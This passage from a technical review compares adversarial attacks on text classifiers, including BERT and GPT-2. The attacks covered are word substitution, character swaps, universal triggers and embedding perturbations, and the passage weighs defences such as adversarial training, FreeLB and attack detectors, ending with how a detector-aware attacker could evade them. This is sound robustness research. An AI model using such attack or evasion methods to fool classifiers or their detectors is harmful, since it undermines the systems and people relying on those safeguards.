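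Two works from 2025 report a small advantage for topic classifiers. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) gives results for undefended classifiers on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of online questions in ten topics. Bouri and Saoud used three substitution attacks: PWWS, a genetic algorithm (GA), and PSO, which runs many searches at once and steers them towards the best results so far.

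| Classifier | Dataset | Accuracy before | After PWWS | After GA | After PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | IMDB | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Convolutional | Yahoo! Answers | 72.6% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Two-way LSTM | IMDB | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Two-way LSTM | Yahoo! Answers | 74.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 6.5% |

The topic classifiers are less accurate than the sentiment classifiers before the attacks but more accurate after them in all six comparisons. Even so, the attacks succeed on most texts in both tasks. The difference between the tasks could reflect the length of IMDB reviews, which gives an attacker many places to make changes.

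Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChar*, instead swapped individual characters for similar-looking ones, which is neither a continuous perturbation nor a word substitution. Their attack chooses where to make changes using an interpreter, a method that estimates each word's importance. Averaged over three interpreters, the attack's success rate was higher on SST-2 than on AG News for six of seven classifiers, including BERT (75.0% compared with 67.3%) and GPT-2 (68.3% compared with 61.0%). The exception was XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, with nearly equal rates of 66.7% and 67.0%.

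Which task is easier to attack depends on the interpreter, however. SHAP, which divides the prediction among the words, gave success rates of 64.7% on SST-2 and 53.3% on AG News. LIME gave 69.6% on SST-2 and 74.6% on AG News. On Yahoo Answers, LIME raised the success rate to between 75% and 81%, depending on the classifier. A better way of finding important words can therefore remove or reverse topic classifiers' apparent advantage, so it is risky to draw conclusions about the task from a single attack.

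### Inserting the same words in every text

Universal triggers provide clearer support for the hypothesis. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues searched for three words that would push a classifier towards one chosen class when added to the start of texts. The chosen class was negative for SST-2 and Yelp, and business for AG News. The table shows the success rates of the standard gradient search by type of pretrained embedding. FastText, like GloVe, is a set of pretrained word vectors.

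| Classifier | Dataset | No pretraining | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SST-2 | 53% | 43% | 85% | 43% |
| LSTM | Yelp | 55% | 81% | 58% | 16% |
| LSTM | AG News | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Convolutional | SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Convolutional | Yelp | 100% | 91% | 100% | 24% |
| Convolutional | AG News | 100% | 88% | 100% | 4% |
| Self-attention | SST-2 | 43% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
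| Self-attention | Yelp | 15% | 97% | 98% | 10% |
| Self-attention | AG News | 2% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Attacks on AG News never succeed more often than attacks on either sentiment dataset with the same classifier and embedding. Length doesn't explain this, since Yelp reviews are much longer than news items and three extra words should matter less in them. Li and colleagues also banned sentiment words from the triggers but describe no similar ban on business words, which should have made AG News easier to attack.

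Part of the gap comes from counting a text as a success whenever the classifier assigns it to the target class, even if it would have done so without the trigger. In a two-class task, every ordinary error on these texts falls into the target class, while in a four-class task the errors can fall into any of three classes. This could explain much of the difference between 10% and 0%, but not the difference between 97% and 0%.

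The choice of network matters at least as much as the dataset. With GloVe, the success rate on AG News was 0% for the self-attention classifier and 88% for the convolutional one. Redundant evidence helps only if the network adds it up. The convolutional network instead uses max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so one trigger word can produce that response no matter how many other words point to the correct topic.

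### Topic words that matter and topic words that don't

One AG News item in the experiments of La Malfa and colleagues is about Dell leaving the low-end consumer PC market in China. Replacing "china" with "u.s." changed the classifier's label from Sci/Tech to World, although the story was still about computers. A single country name shouldn't have this effect if topic labels always rest on repeated evidence, but the example shows more about borderline texts than about country names. This is the low-confidence technology item mentioned earlier, where a change to almost any word could switch the label. Replacing "exits" with "misses", which isn't tied to any topic, also switched it.

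Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021), in *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*, found the opposite pattern. Their XLM-R classifier sorts English and Russian texts into ten genres, such as news, instructions and fiction. They listed keywords that were unusually frequent in each genre, and many of these reflected topics. The list for news included "disarmament" and "budget", and the list for instructions "device" and "screen". They then replaced a share of these keywords with keywords from another genre chosen at random.

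| Keywords replaced | English texts with a new label | Russian texts with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 15.5% | 10.0% |

Even replacing all the listed keywords changed few labels. The English figures are also consistent with redundant evidence. If each vulnerable text depended on one keyword, replacing half of the keywords should have changed nearly 8% of labels, about half as many as replacing all of them. It changed only 2.5%, so most of these texts changed label only when several keywords were replaced together.

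This is still weak evidence about topic classification. Genre depends largely on style, and Lepekhin and Sharoff call it a non-topical task. A good genre classifier should ignore a swapped topic word, so its stability could mean that it relied on other features. TextFooler changed the label of 35.8% of the English texts on the same task, more than twice as many as the full keyword swap did. The words that mattered to the classifier often weren't on the keyword lists. In one case, replacing "this charity" with "that charity" changed a text's label from promotion to argument.

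### Length, classes and margins

Text length can produce a difference between tasks under a continuous attack even if the classifiers treat individual words identically. In an averaging classifier with $T$ words, the gradient at each word is $w/T$, so the joined gradient has norm $\|w\|_2/\sqrt{T}$. For a text with margin $m$, the safe radius is

$$\rho = \frac{m\sqrt{T}}{\|w\|_2}$$

La Malfa and colleagues report average lengths of about 231 words for IMDB reviews and 37 for AG News items. With equal margins and weights, the radius for a typical review would be $\sqrt{231/37}$, or about 2.5, times the radius for a typical news item. But the attack would move each word by the same distance in both, $\rho/\sqrt{T} = m/\|w\|_2$, so the review's radius is larger only because the perturbation is spread over more words.

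If only one word's embedding can change, the radius is $mT/\|w\|_2$, which is proportional to the text's length. The classifiers of La Malfa and colleagues read at most 100 words of a review and 49 of a news item, so length could explain a roughly 2- to 3-fold difference between their one-word radii. With task-trained embeddings, the IMDB radius is at least 3.7 times the AG News radius. Length probably doesn't explain all of that difference, but the AG News classifier was also less accurate and may have had smaller margins.

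For a classifier that averages embeddings, the upper limit on block sensitivity doesn't depend on the text's length. Hahn and colleagues proved that block sensitivity is at most $2L^2C^2$, where $C$ is the largest norm of an embedding and $L$ limits how fast the output can change with the average. Rewriting a share $q$ of the words moves the average by at most $2Cq$, which limits that group's sensitivity to $2L^2C^2q^2$. The shares of all groups add up to 1 for a text of any length, so their squares add up to at most 1. A long review can therefore have a larger safe radius than a short one but the same upper limit on its block sensitivity.

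More classes usually make an untargeted attack easier, because the attacker needs to cross only the closest of several boundaries. Suppose an attack can reach each wrong class on 20% of texts, independently of the others. It then succeeds on 20% of texts with two classes, 49% with four and 87% with ten. In practice the wrong classes aren't independent, but adding classes still makes the attack easier. Topic datasets tend to have more classes, which works against the hypothesis and makes the remaining accuracy on Yahoo! Answers more notable. The extra classes don't help an attack that targets one particular class, such as business.

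The number of classes would also affect a comparison based on block sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues give each class its own output between −1 and 1 and use the largest variance among these outputs. If a language model rewrites the whole text and all classes are equally common, each output has a variance of $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one divided by the number of classes. The variance is 1 for two classes, 0.75 for four and 0.36 for ten. A topic task could therefore appear less sensitive just because it has more labels.

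Classifiers with equal accuracy can have different margins, and the margin alone doesn't determine the radius. Doubling all the weights in the averaging classifier doubles both the margin and the gradient, so the radius stays the same. A fair comparison has to match texts by the ratio of margin to gradient norm, or at least report both. Matching by confidence isn't enough, because a text with 55% confidence may have a single close rival in a two-class task and several distant ones in a ten-class task.

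Similarity thresholds affect substitution attacks unevenly. When Lepekhin and Sharoff removed TextFooler's sentence-similarity threshold of 0.84, its success rate rose only from 35.8% to 36.2% on English texts and stayed at 51.4% on Russian texts. But when Hauser and colleagues tested a stricter comparison with the original text, the gap between Yelp and AG News widened from 5.5 to 24.2 percentage points. The size of a difference between tasks can therefore depend on a setting unrelated to either classifier.

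### Task or dataset?

Results often differ more between datasets for the same task than between the two tasks. In the GloVe results of La Malfa and colleagues, single replacements succeeded on 39.7% of IMDB reviews and 81.1% of SST sentences, a gap of 41 percentage points within sentiment. Within topic, the gap between AG News and NEWS was 74 points. The averages for the two tasks were almost the same, at 60.4% for sentiment and 59.5% for topic. Topic classifiers therefore look far more fragile than sentiment classifiers if only IMDB and NEWS are compared, and far less fragile if only SST and AG News are compared.

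La Malfa and colleagues attribute the pattern to text length instead of task. They suggest that the prediction depends on many words spread throughout a long text, but may depend on very few in a short one. This fits both pairs of datasets, since the longer texts were harder to attack within each task. It also means that a long review can contain the repeated evidence that the hypothesis associates with topic classification, and a short headline can contain the single decisive word that the hypothesis associates with sentiment.

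AG News, a topic dataset, seems harder to attack than several sentiment datasets when the attacker inserts fixed trigger words or has to use synonyms. The trigger results are the best evidence that text length doesn't fully explain this difference. But they come from a single topic dataset, and the advantage disappears with most convolutional networks. For continuous attacks, the guaranteed radii don't show that either topic or sentiment classifiers are generally more robust.

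Product reviews would allow a much cleaner test, because the same review can be labeled by both sentiment and product type. Two classifiers with the same architecture and embeddings could be trained on identical texts, one for each label, with two classes each. If changing the product classifier's predictions then took more word replacements at the same ratio of margin to gradient norm, neither text length nor vocabulary could explain the difference. Measuring its safe radius on the same reviews would show whether this advantage extends to continuous attacks, although it would not in the averaging classifier.

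## Does training against embedding perturbations make a classifier robust?

Training on perturbed embeddings usually makes a classifier slightly more accurate on ordinary text. It also raises accuracy under substitution attacks, although many of those attacks still succeed. There is less evidence about continuous attacks, even though these are the attacks the training imitates.

### An attack inside every training step

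Adversarial training attacks the classifier while it is still learning. For each batch of texts, an inner search looks for a perturbation within the budget that raises the loss. An outer update then changes the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed embeddings. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over training texts $s$ with labels $y$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(s + r, y; \theta) \Big]$$

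Miyato and colleagues used the one-step attack as the inner search and added the perturbed loss to the ordinary loss, so their classifier learned from both versions of each text. When updating the weights, they treated the perturbation as a fixed vector, although it depends on the weights.

In the averaging classifier, "the superb film" had a score of 0.667, and an attack with a budget of 1.0 lowered it to 0.089. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, the loss is 0.41 without the attack and 0.65 with it. Adversarial training therefore makes a larger update to raise the score than ordinary training would, because the classifier rates the attacked review as barely positive and the original as fairly clearly positive.

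Virtual adversarial training replaces the correct label with the classifier's own output. It measures the change in that output by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For example, a shift from 0.82 and 0.18 to 0.70 and 0.30 has a divergence of about 0.04. The method works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the text and record its class probabilities.
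2. Add a very small random vector to the embeddings and compute the gradient of the divergence at that point.
3. Scale this gradient to the length of the budget and use it as the perturbation.
4. Update the weights to reduce the divergence between the recorded probabilities and those for the perturbed text.

Step 2 needs the random vector because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the unperturbed text, where the divergence is at its minimum. No step uses a label, so the method can also learn from unlabelled texts. IMDB has 50,000 unlabelled reviews in addition to its 25,000 labelled training reviews. However, the method also stabilises wrong predictions.

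### Why the embeddings must be normalised

A network can defeat the training by learning longer embeddings. If every embedding in the averaging classifier becomes ten times as long, the score of "the superb film" rises from 0.667 to 6.67. The gradient doesn't change, so an attack with a budget of 1.0 still lowers the score by only 0.577, which is now 9% of the score instead of 87%. The safe radius grows from 1.155 to 11.55, but the distances between words also grow tenfold, so the classifier is no more robust relative to those distances.

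Miyato and colleagues therefore feed the network a normalised version of each embedding $v_k$:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

The formula uses a separate frequency-weighted mean and variance for each embedding dimension. Multiplying all the embeddings by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so $\bar{v}_k$ doesn't change. The network therefore can't make the perturbation budget negligible by scaling up all the embeddings, though it can still move particular words apart. Normalisation has little effect on its own. Without adversarial training, the IMDB error was 7.39% with normalised embeddings and 7.33% with unnormalised ones.

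### Accuracy on unaltered text

The table gives error rates on unaltered text from two sets of experiments with LSTM classifiers. In each cell, the first figure comes from Miyato and colleagues and the second from Sato and colleagues, who reimplemented the same methods. Elec contains Amazon reviews of electronics, and Rotten Tomatoes contains short extracts from film reviews.

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
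|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | sentiment | 7.39% / 7.05% | 6.21% / 6.12% | 5.91% / 5.69% |
| Elec | sentiment | 6.24% / 6.24% | 5.61% / 5.94% | 5.54% / 5.66% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | sentiment | 17.9% / 17.4% | 16.8% / 15.8% | 19.1% / 14.3% |
| RCV1 | topic | 7.40% / 12.01% | 7.12% / 10.93% | 7.05% / 11.80% |
| DBpedia | topic | 0.90% / 0.94% | 0.79% / 0.92% | 0.76% / 0.91% |

On IMDB, virtual adversarial training removed about a fifth of the errors in both experiments. Random noise helped much less. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments, the error rate with random noise was 7.20% with labelled reviews alone and 6.78% when the unlabelled reviews were added. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters, as expected from the argument about noise in many dimensions.

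The one clear failure is virtual adversarial training on Rotten Tomatoes, where the error rose from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suggest the loss on nearly eight million unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 short labelled texts, so the network learned to make stable predictions rather than correct ones. Sato and colleagues got a large improvement from the same method on this dataset, which suggests the problem was the balance between the two losses.

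In topic classification, Sato and colleagues got their best result on RCV1 by restricting perturbations to directions towards real words, which lowered the error from 12.01% to 10.07%. They acknowledge that their baseline was slightly weak because they lacked the resources to pretrain a large language model. Miyato and colleagues had an error of only 7.40% before any adversarial training. On DBpedia, the restricted method had an error of 0.99%, slightly worse than ordinary training. There was little room for improvement there, and a difference of 0.02 percentage points is only 14 of the 70,000 test texts.

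### What happens to "good" and "bad"

On IMDB, adversarial training moved "bad" from third to 19th among the nearest neighbours of "good", and virtual adversarial training moved it to 21st. The cosine distance between the two words rose from 0.361 to 0.463 with adversarial training and 0.464 with virtual adversarial training, but only to 0.377 when training with random noise. "Good" fell from fourth to 36th among the nearest neighbours of "bad".

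Miyato and colleagues explain that after this training, a small change to the embeddings should no longer be able to reverse a sentence's meaning. This requirement separates some words but not others. Suppose two texts have opposite labels and differ only in that one has "good" where the other has "bad". If the embeddings of these words are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the point halfway between the texts is within $\varepsilon$ of both, so the classifier would have to give it both labels. Two words can stay as close together as before if swapping them leaves the label unchanged.

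This condition sets only a minimum distance, which is 10 for a budget of 5. A normalised embedding of 256 numbers has a typical length of 16, and for two words of that length a cosine distance of 0.361 corresponds to an ordinary distance of about 13.6. "Good" and "bad" were therefore probably already more than the minimum distance apart before the training separated them further. Further separation is still useful because it can raise the margin of the perturbed text.

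Virtual adversarial training also changed the distances between words of the same sentiment. The 15 nearest neighbours of "great" moved closer to it, but the weaker "good" went from third nearest to 15th. After training, the embeddings seem to depend more on how strongly a word supports a label and less on which nouns it can describe.

After training against embedding perturbations, "good" can still be decisive, and replacing it with "bad" should still change the label. But its embedding must be moved farther before it resembles that of a word with the opposite effect. An attack that considers only the ten nearest neighbours of each word, as in the method of Sato and colleagues, could no longer move "good" towards "bad". However, the positions of a few opinion words don't show whether the classifier has also stopped relying on words such as "this" and "of", which some attacks exploit.

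### Training larger language models

A projected attack with $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes, which makes adversarial training expensive for a large model. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, observed that each backward pass can provide the gradient for the weights as well as the gradient for the perturbation. Standard training with a projected attack uses the weight gradient only at the final perturbation. FreeLB also uses the earlier ones:

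1. Start with a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute both gradients at the current perturbation.
3. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to a running total, and use the other gradient to take one projected step with the perturbation.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there have been $K$ passes.
5. Update the weights once, using the total.

The update therefore averages over $K$ perturbed copies of each text. Many language models use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network during training. Zhu and colleagues keep the same parts switched off through all $K$ steps, because otherwise each step would attack a slightly different network.

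On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, the method raised the overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger RoBERTa-large. On the SST-2 sentiment task, BERT-base improved only from 93.5% to 93.6%. The larger model gained less overall, but it also had different pretraining and a higher starting score, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

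Adversarial training produced these small gains for text, but it can lower an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. Zhu and colleagues cite drops of up to 10% on the CIFAR-10 dataset and 15% on ImageNet. The difference may arise because the perturbation budgets for text are small relative to the distance between words, so the classifier is rarely trained to ignore a difference that matters.

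### Resistance to continuous attacks

Higher accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show that a classifier can withstand an attack. Miyato and colleagues give some direct evidence, because they also tracked the loss on IMDB test reviews under a one-step attack with an L2 budget of 5. A normalised review of average length has an L2 norm of about 247, so the budget is about 2% of that norm. Adversarial training and virtual adversarial training both lowered the loss under attack. The loss stayed low with virtual adversarial training, but with adversarial training it began to rise again later in training because the method had overfitted the labelled reviews.

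The loss doesn't measure how many labels changed. An increase from 0.1 to 0.5 is large, but at 0.5 the correct class still has a probability of 0.61. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training, and a network that learns to resist one-step attacks can still be vulnerable to attacks with many steps. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with only a few projected steps left the loss surface so uneven that stronger attacks could still succeed.

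The FreeLB paper reports that a projected attack raised the loss near a text less after FreeLB training than after standard training, as measured by the largest rise found. This supports the claim that FreeLB makes the output more stable around that text. A stricter test would attack with more steps than the training used and report accuracy at several limits on perturbation size.

Zhu and colleagues also describe their embedding attack as strictly stronger than an attack on the words, since it can make changes that no text could produce. The attack can move an embedding in more directions than a word replacement can, but only within the distance limit set for training. Replacing a word with a synonym moves its embedding all the way to the synonym's, which may be far outside that limit. A classifier that resists perturbations within the limit therefore isn't guaranteed to resist synonym replacement.

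### Resistance to substitution attacks

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared defences under the same limits on attacks. Each attack could try at most 50 replacements per word and had to keep the altered sentence's similarity to the original at 0.84 or higher. It could change up to 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% of those in an IMDB review, and could query the classifier at most 50 times per word of text. The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News under three substitution attacks.

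| Training | Unaltered text | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Projected attack on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| Altered texts added to the training data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| Altered texts and mixtures of texts (MixADA) | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |

Perturbing the embeddings during training improved robustness, but adding altered texts to the training data improved it considerably more against TextFooler and TextBugger. The gap was small for BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from BERT's predictions rather than from a fixed set of neighbouring words. Altered texts may work best when the attacker's replacements resemble those used in training, whereas embedding perturbations don't depend on a list of synonyms.

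Li and colleagues then let FreeLB search a larger region with more steps, and called this version FreeLB++. On AG News, it raised accuracy on unaltered text by 0.6 percentage points and beat the best earlier defence against TextFooler by 13.6 points. The smaller region and fewer steps seem to have been an important limit on the original method.

Bouri and Saoud list results for more of these methods on IMDB, again with BERT and TextFooler.

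| Training | Unaltered text | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| InfoBERT | 92.0% | 19.0% |
| Projected attack on embeddings | 93.2% | 26.0% |
| TAVAT, with token budgets | 93.0% | 28.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% |

Every method improved accuracy under attack, and all but InfoBERT also improved accuracy on unaltered text. Even with FreeLB++, TextFooler made the classifier mislabel about half of the reviews it had labelled correctly before the attack. TAVAT's token budgets gave no advantage over FreeLB. The methods may not all have faced exactly the same attack limits, so small differences mean little. Many of TextFooler's replacements change the meaning of the text, so perfect accuracy under attack isn't the right target.

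The way an experiment applies an attack can affect the measured accuracy more than the choice of defence does. For BERT on IMDB under the TextFooler attack, Bouri and Saoud report an accuracy of 19.4% with ASCC, a defence that trains on mixtures of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. Shen and colleagues report 82.0% for the same defence, model, dataset and attack, but they appear to have generated a fixed set of altered texts from the undefended classifier and tested each defence on those texts. Altered texts mainly fool the classifier they were made for, so a defended classifier can label them correctly and still be easy to fool with texts generated against it.

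### Limiting sensitivity with growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud's own method, from 2025, has no inner attack. It penalises an upper limit on how fast a part of the network can change. A growth bound matrix $M$ has one entry for every pair of an output $F_i$ and an input $x_j$, and the entry must be at least as large as the derivative anywhere in the permitted range:

$$\left| \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x) \right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for all } x$$

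If the inputs change by $\delta$, output $i$ can change by at most $\sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j|$. For example, if row $i$ of $M$ has entries 0.5 and 0.1 and the inputs change by 0.2 and −0.3, output $i$ can change by at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.13. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and all the entries of $M$.

The test used 1,000 texts from each dataset, with GloVe embeddings. The attacker could choose among the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5. The comparison method, interval bound propagation (IBP), trains a network with guaranteed limits on its outputs. The results below are for a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB.

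| Training | Unaltered text | PWWS | Genetic algorithm | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| ASCC | 84.3% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 75.5% |
| Growth bound matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

Unlike the other defences, the new method preserved accuracy on unaltered text. On Yahoo! Answers, the same network was 67.0% to 68.6% accurate under the three attacks and 73.0% accurate on unaltered text. The method was less effective for S4, a network that updates a running state with linear equations. S4's accuracy on IMDB was 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO. Bouri and Saoud report that BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 90.6%, 1.5 percentage points below its accuracy on unaltered text.

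The guarantee covers less than these results might suggest. For the LSTM, the matrix limits the change in a single step from one word to the next. A proof about the label would have to follow that change through every later word and compare it with the margin. Bouri and Saoud's introduction calls 84.3% on IMDB "certified robust accuracy", but their results report the same figure as accuracy measured under PSO, a single attack, which doesn't prove that all other attacks would fail.

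They also report that the sum of the matrix entries fell from 10,475 to 4,010 for a convolutional network. This is weak evidence of robustness because the matrix covers only the convolution and pooling. Halving the weights and biases of the convolutional layer and doubling the weights of the next layer would halve the sum without changing any prediction. Longer embeddings can similarly make a perturbation budget look small. Accuracy under attack is better evidence, and it would be stronger if the attacks were designed against this method.

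### Detecting altered texts by word importance

Another defence tries to detect attacks without changing the classifier. TextShield, by Shen and colleagues, computes four gradient-based measures of each word's importance. A separate LSTM processes the values for each measure, and a final layer combines the four results to predict whether the text has been altered. If TextShield flags the text, it replaces the most important words with common synonyms and classifies the text again.

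Shen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of altered texts the detector found with the share of its alarms that were correct. For BERT on AG News, IMDB and Yelp, the scores were between 89.9% and 97.5% for four substitution attacks. The team trained the detector without the attack being tested, which is a useful precaution. But two of the four attacks are versions of the same genetic algorithm, so for at least those two, the detector had usually been trained on a close relative. F1 was lower for attacks that rewrite sentences, between 76.9% and 81.4%, and was about 85% for one that swaps characters for similar-looking ones.

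The whole system also lowers accuracy on unaltered text, from 92.3% to 88.3% for BERT on IMDB. Its accuracy on texts altered by BERT-Attack was only 63.0% to 64.5% across three datasets, even though the detector was trained on that attack.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* measures the importance of each of the 20 most important words and how far masking each one shifts the sentence representation. A small network takes these numbers as input, in word order. With gradient-based importance, its detection accuracy averaged 88.5% over 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack. The lowest was 75.5%, for BERT-Attack on IMDB with DeBERTa, and all five results below 85% were for BERT-Attack.

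Detectors trained on one attack transferred unevenly to others, as the F1 scores in the table show. DeepWordBug is an attack that misspells words.

| Training attack | Test attack | F1 on the training attack | F1 on the test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.943 | 0.875 |
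| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.649 |

A detector trained only on misspellings was poor at finding BERT-Attack's substitutions. Detectors transferred better between datasets. One trained on Yelp had an F1 of 0.878 on IMDB, almost the same as its 0.883 on Yelp.

Half the texts in these tests were altered, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose a detector finds 90% of altered texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 10 of 1,000 texts are altered, it will find 9 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

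The detector may also be partly measuring low confidence. Altered texts tend to lie near the decision boundary, where the gradients of the loss are larger. An attacker could keep altering a text until the classifier gave the wrong label with high confidence, and the gradients might then look normal.

Neither Shen and colleagues nor the GPS experiments tested an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could search for replacements that change the label while keeping the detector's score low. The reported accuracies therefore apply to attacks not designed to avoid detection.
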